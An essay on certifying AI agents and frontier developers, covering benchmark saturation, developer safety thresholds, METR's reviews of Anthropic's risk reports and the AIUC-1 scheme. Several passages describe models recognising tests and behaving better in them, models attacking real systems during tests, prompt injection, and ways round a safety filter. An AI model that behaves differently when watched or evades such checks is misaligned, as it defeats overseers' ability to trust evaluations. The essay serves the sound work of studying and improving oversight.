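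Models can also become too capable for a test to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's latest report on its models, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have also saturated.

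How much this matters depends on the claim. An airport that wants a competent agent can be satisfied with a perfect score, because it only needs the agent to reach a minimum level of ability. But a regulator who wants to know that a model *cannot* help someone build a weapon needs to know the most the model can do, which can't be determined from a perfect score on even the hardest available test.

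Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), who work at an AI company, object to scores for a different reason in *Machine Psychometrics*. They accept that task success may be enough to evaluate a narrow model but argue that it is not enough for a general agent. A model can answer correctly and still give way to a user who is confident and wrong. They would replace the single score with a profile that includes such tendencies. Some of these are easy to measure and set thresholds for. The airport could take 1,000 correct drone reports from its agent, have an airline employee insist that each drone was a gull, and count how many reports the agent changes.

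### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour. Certifiers can therefore no longer assume that a model behaves the same way in both settings, although its ability to recognise a test doesn't prove that it acts differently in one.

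Suppose the airport's agent fails on 5% of real reports, but recognises 80% of the test tasks and makes no mistakes on those. Its failure rate in the test is then 1%, which gives it a 79% chance of passing a 1,000-task test for a 2% limit. In a 10,000-task test, its chance of passing is over 99%, so lengthening the test, which normally protects the buyer, makes the wrong verdict almost certain.

A better approach is to make the test hard to recognise. The certifier could copy real alerts from last year, change the names and dates, mix them into the agent's ordinary work, and divert the outgoing messages to a dummy mailbox. This is feasible for a report-writing agent but much harder for rare and dangerous situations, such as an opportunity to disable a monitoring system, because real examples are scarce and invented ones may look staged.

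### Thresholds that the developer sets

The largest AI developers have frameworks that tie levels of capability to safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" level in biology for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. A model at that level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. These frameworks link measurement to action, as Darling and colleagues ask, but the thresholds are defined in words, so somebody has to judge whether test results amount to "meaningful" help.

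The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a similar structure for the most capable models. Signing it is voluntary, but it helps providers meet binding duties under the AI Act. The provider defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. Because the provider chooses the tiers, the Code has the same weakness as a quality standard that lets a detector's maker decide what miss rate is acceptable.

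The Code also covers the organisation behind the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's Commitment 8, which requires providers to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people given these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor can check these arrangements without a settled science of AI risk, but this check does not measure how dangerous the model is.

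A threshold also needs a response that the developer will carry out even if it becomes expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy the unilateral commitments to pause if it could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed this among its failings and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary flexibility. Amodei also argued that a company at the frontier has much more influence on the industry's standards. That may be a good reason not to pause alone, but a certifier cannot treat a pause as a safeguard if the developer is free to decide against it.

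It can be hard to establish that a developer has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows. The company's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with before AI began to speed it up, as a warning sign. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged in August that it had not reached this threshold, though with less confidence than before. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

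Five days later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in the amended S-1 filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. Acting on a forecast is sensible when safeguards take months to build, but a forecast is harder for an auditor to check than a record. If the developer wrote down the expected pace and the date in advance, an outsider could later compare the forecast with what happened.

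### Narrow guarantees for language models

Statistical guarantees for language models exist, but they cover much less than trustworthiness. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) adapts conformal prediction to written answers. The method splits an answer into separate claims, scores the model's confidence in each and deletes those below a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using questions for which people have checked the claims, so that everything left in the answer is correct in, for example, 90% of new cases. In the paper's experiments, the method kept most of the original text.

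The guarantee holds on average over questions like those in the calibration set. It would not carry over from geography questions to questions about drug doses. The method could also meet it by deleting nearly everything. With an agent, each step changes the model's next input, so the steps are not exchangeable. The engineer can still treat each complete task as one case if the tasks come from one defined use.

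Another guarantee covers attacks that get round a model's safeguards by adding a string of odd characters to the end of a forbidden request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Aounon Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that checks the whole request, then checks it again with one, two and up to 20 tokens (pieces of text) removed from the end. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of these shortened versions is the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught the plain request. In the paper's tests, this guaranteed the detection of 92% of harmful requests with one filter.

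The attacker can avoid the guarantee by rephrasing the request or scattering the extra tokens through it. The filter would have to check about 21,000 versions to cover three tokens anywhere in a 50-token request.

Engineers can prove more about the software around an agent than about the model inside it. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model turns the user's request into a fixed program before the system reads any outside text. A second model reads that text but cannot change the program, and ordinary software checks where each piece of data may go. The system completed 77% of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one.

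At the airport, this guarantee would mean that a malicious email could not make the agent send its report to a stranger. The email could still put a false time into the report, because the guarantee covers the agent's actions and not the truth of what it reads. For a defined use with few permissions, such a guarantee is valuable evidence that the certifier can list next to the failure rate.

Sokolov and colleagues also applied their confidence intervals for combined scores to a simulated agent. The intervals do not bound the agent's behavior on tasks unlike those in the sample.

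### Who checks the developer

Certifiers can also ask a developer for a safety case. An early attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a fuller argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It makes eight main claims and lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

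The claims express likelihoods in words. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If a reader takes these to mean a 2% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of stopping the harm, the remaining risk is 0.8%. If another reader takes them to mean 5% and 55%, it is 2.25%, nearly three times as much. The certifier and the developer would have to agree on the numbers before either could say whether the case meets a risk limit.

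The report's estimate of misalignment risk does change with evidence. It rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, which SiliconANGLE attributes to incidents in which Anthropic's models had attacked real systems during tests. Such incidents are also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a group of transcripts that later yielded a fourth, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

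METR has reviewed several of these reports. METR (2026) examined the February section on automated research and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests.

The October review was similarly mixed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

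A conclusion based on limited capabilities stops holding as models improve. In June, METR's hardest tasks had already failed to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities, although METR thought the model probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. An argument based on safeguards would hold for longer, because the developer could apply the same safeguards to a new model, but it would have to show that they still work against the stronger model.

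The terms of METR's work also differ from one review to the next, as three examples from 2026 show.

| Work by METR | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access | Could review and edit |
| October: misalignment review | The internal risk report alone | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
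| November: pace of AI research | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and did |

METR (2026) did the September work under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to protect. The November redactions mattered more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. That is plausible, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

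Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds to Anthropic's September promise to give embedded outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticism is good evidence that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but weaker evidence of what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, since no rule obliges Anthropic to stop.

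None of these reviews is a certification, because no independent body has set the requirement that the developer must meet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. Companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants developers to publish the evidence so that other researchers can work out what a good standard would require.

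### Schemes for agents and for frontier developers

Companies can already have their agents certified commercially under AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It requires outside tests at least every three months, for example of harmful outputs, invented facts and unsafe use of tools, and companies renew the certificate each year. These checks are much more frequent than under the AI Act, where certificates can last up to four years, but a supplier may still replace an agent's underlying model between quarterly tests.

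Outside firms carry out the assessments. One of them, the accounting firm Sensiba (2026), announced in November that it had become a fully accredited assessor. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lets certified companies show a trustmark in its public registry (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). The American accountants' institute has joined AIUC in offering a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A month later, the financial software company BlackLine announced that its agent platform had earned the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

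An insurer has a useful incentive, since it loses money when the agents it covers cause damage. But it also earns money by signing up customers, and it may care little about harm that nobody can claim for. A trustmark does not display a failure rate, so the airport should ask for the list of test tasks, the tools the agent had, and the number of runs and failures. A certificate for an agent that answers customers' questions is poor evidence about one that writes to the police.

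*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Like the grades of evidence for robustness, these levels rank how thorough the checking was, so a dangerous developer could receive a high level and a bad report. They would still help readers compare a review of one document with a review based on months of access to a company's staff and records.

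METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader assessment, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risks from agents the companies use internally. The pilot covered one month, and a regular scheme would have to repeat it because a company may give its agents new permissions at any time.

### A defined use, or the developer and its case

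One conclusion is that certifiers should certify only defined uses. The airport's report-writing agent has tasks that can be described, a short list of tools and a limit on failures. The tester can draw fresh alerts, run each several times and repeat the test whenever the model, tools or permissions change. The certificate would name the model, tools and permissions tested. Such a certificate would meet the four criteria about as well as the drone detector's does, except that the agent, unlike the detector, may recognize that it is being tested.

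Its weakness is that it covers only the defined use. A certificate for the agent would not show whether the same model could help a criminal attack the airport's network. It would also not cover harm inside the developer's company, where staff may use a model heavily before any customer sees it. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff used an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 in this way.

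That is the main reason to certify the developer and its safety case. Thousands of customers can rely on a single review, which can cover unreleased models, internal permissions, security and incident reports. Such a review should examine, for example, the classifiers that block dangerous requests. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. An airport testing its own agent would not have found that gap.

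But the evidence does not yet support a pass mark for developers. METR twice agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the evidence offered for them, and a certificate marked only "low risk" would have hidden that disagreement. For now, certifiers have good grounds to certify agents for narrow uses, while outside evaluators should publish reviews of frontier developers without calling them certificates. Buyers of a narrow agent should read both its certificate and the review of its developer, because the agent's certifiers assume that the developer's security and monitoring are adequate.

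### Comparing the test with what happens

A certifier could check whether certificates for defined uses work by comparing each agent's test results with its results in real use. Suppose it certifies 30 agents that failed on about 1% of their test tasks. Independent reviewers then check 2,000 randomly chosen real tasks per agent. If the agents fail on about 1% of those too, the tests predict real performance well. If they fail on 4%, the certifier should find out whether the real tasks are harder or the agents recognise the tests. To do this, it could hide copies of the original test tasks in the agents' ordinary work. If the agents also fail on 4% of the hidden copies, harder tasks cannot explain the gap.

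Developers' safety cases need predictions that could turn out to be wrong. A company could state in advance that its internal agents will take at most two serious unsanctioned actions per million tasks over the next six months, and outside evaluators could count them. Over ten million tasks, the company would expect at most 20. If the evaluators found 35, chance would be a poor explanation, since a rate of two per million would produce 35 or more only about 0.15% of the time. The evaluators should count several failures with the same cause as one incident, and they would need the right to publish the count.

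It will take longer to learn whether a favourable review predicts a safer company, because there are few frontier developers. If evaluators ranked the four companies in METR's pilot by the quality of their safety cases, that ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of exactly matching a ranking by incidents a year later through luck alone. Evaluators would need several years of such comparisons, with the same definition of an incident at every company, before a regulator could base a pass mark on their reviews.
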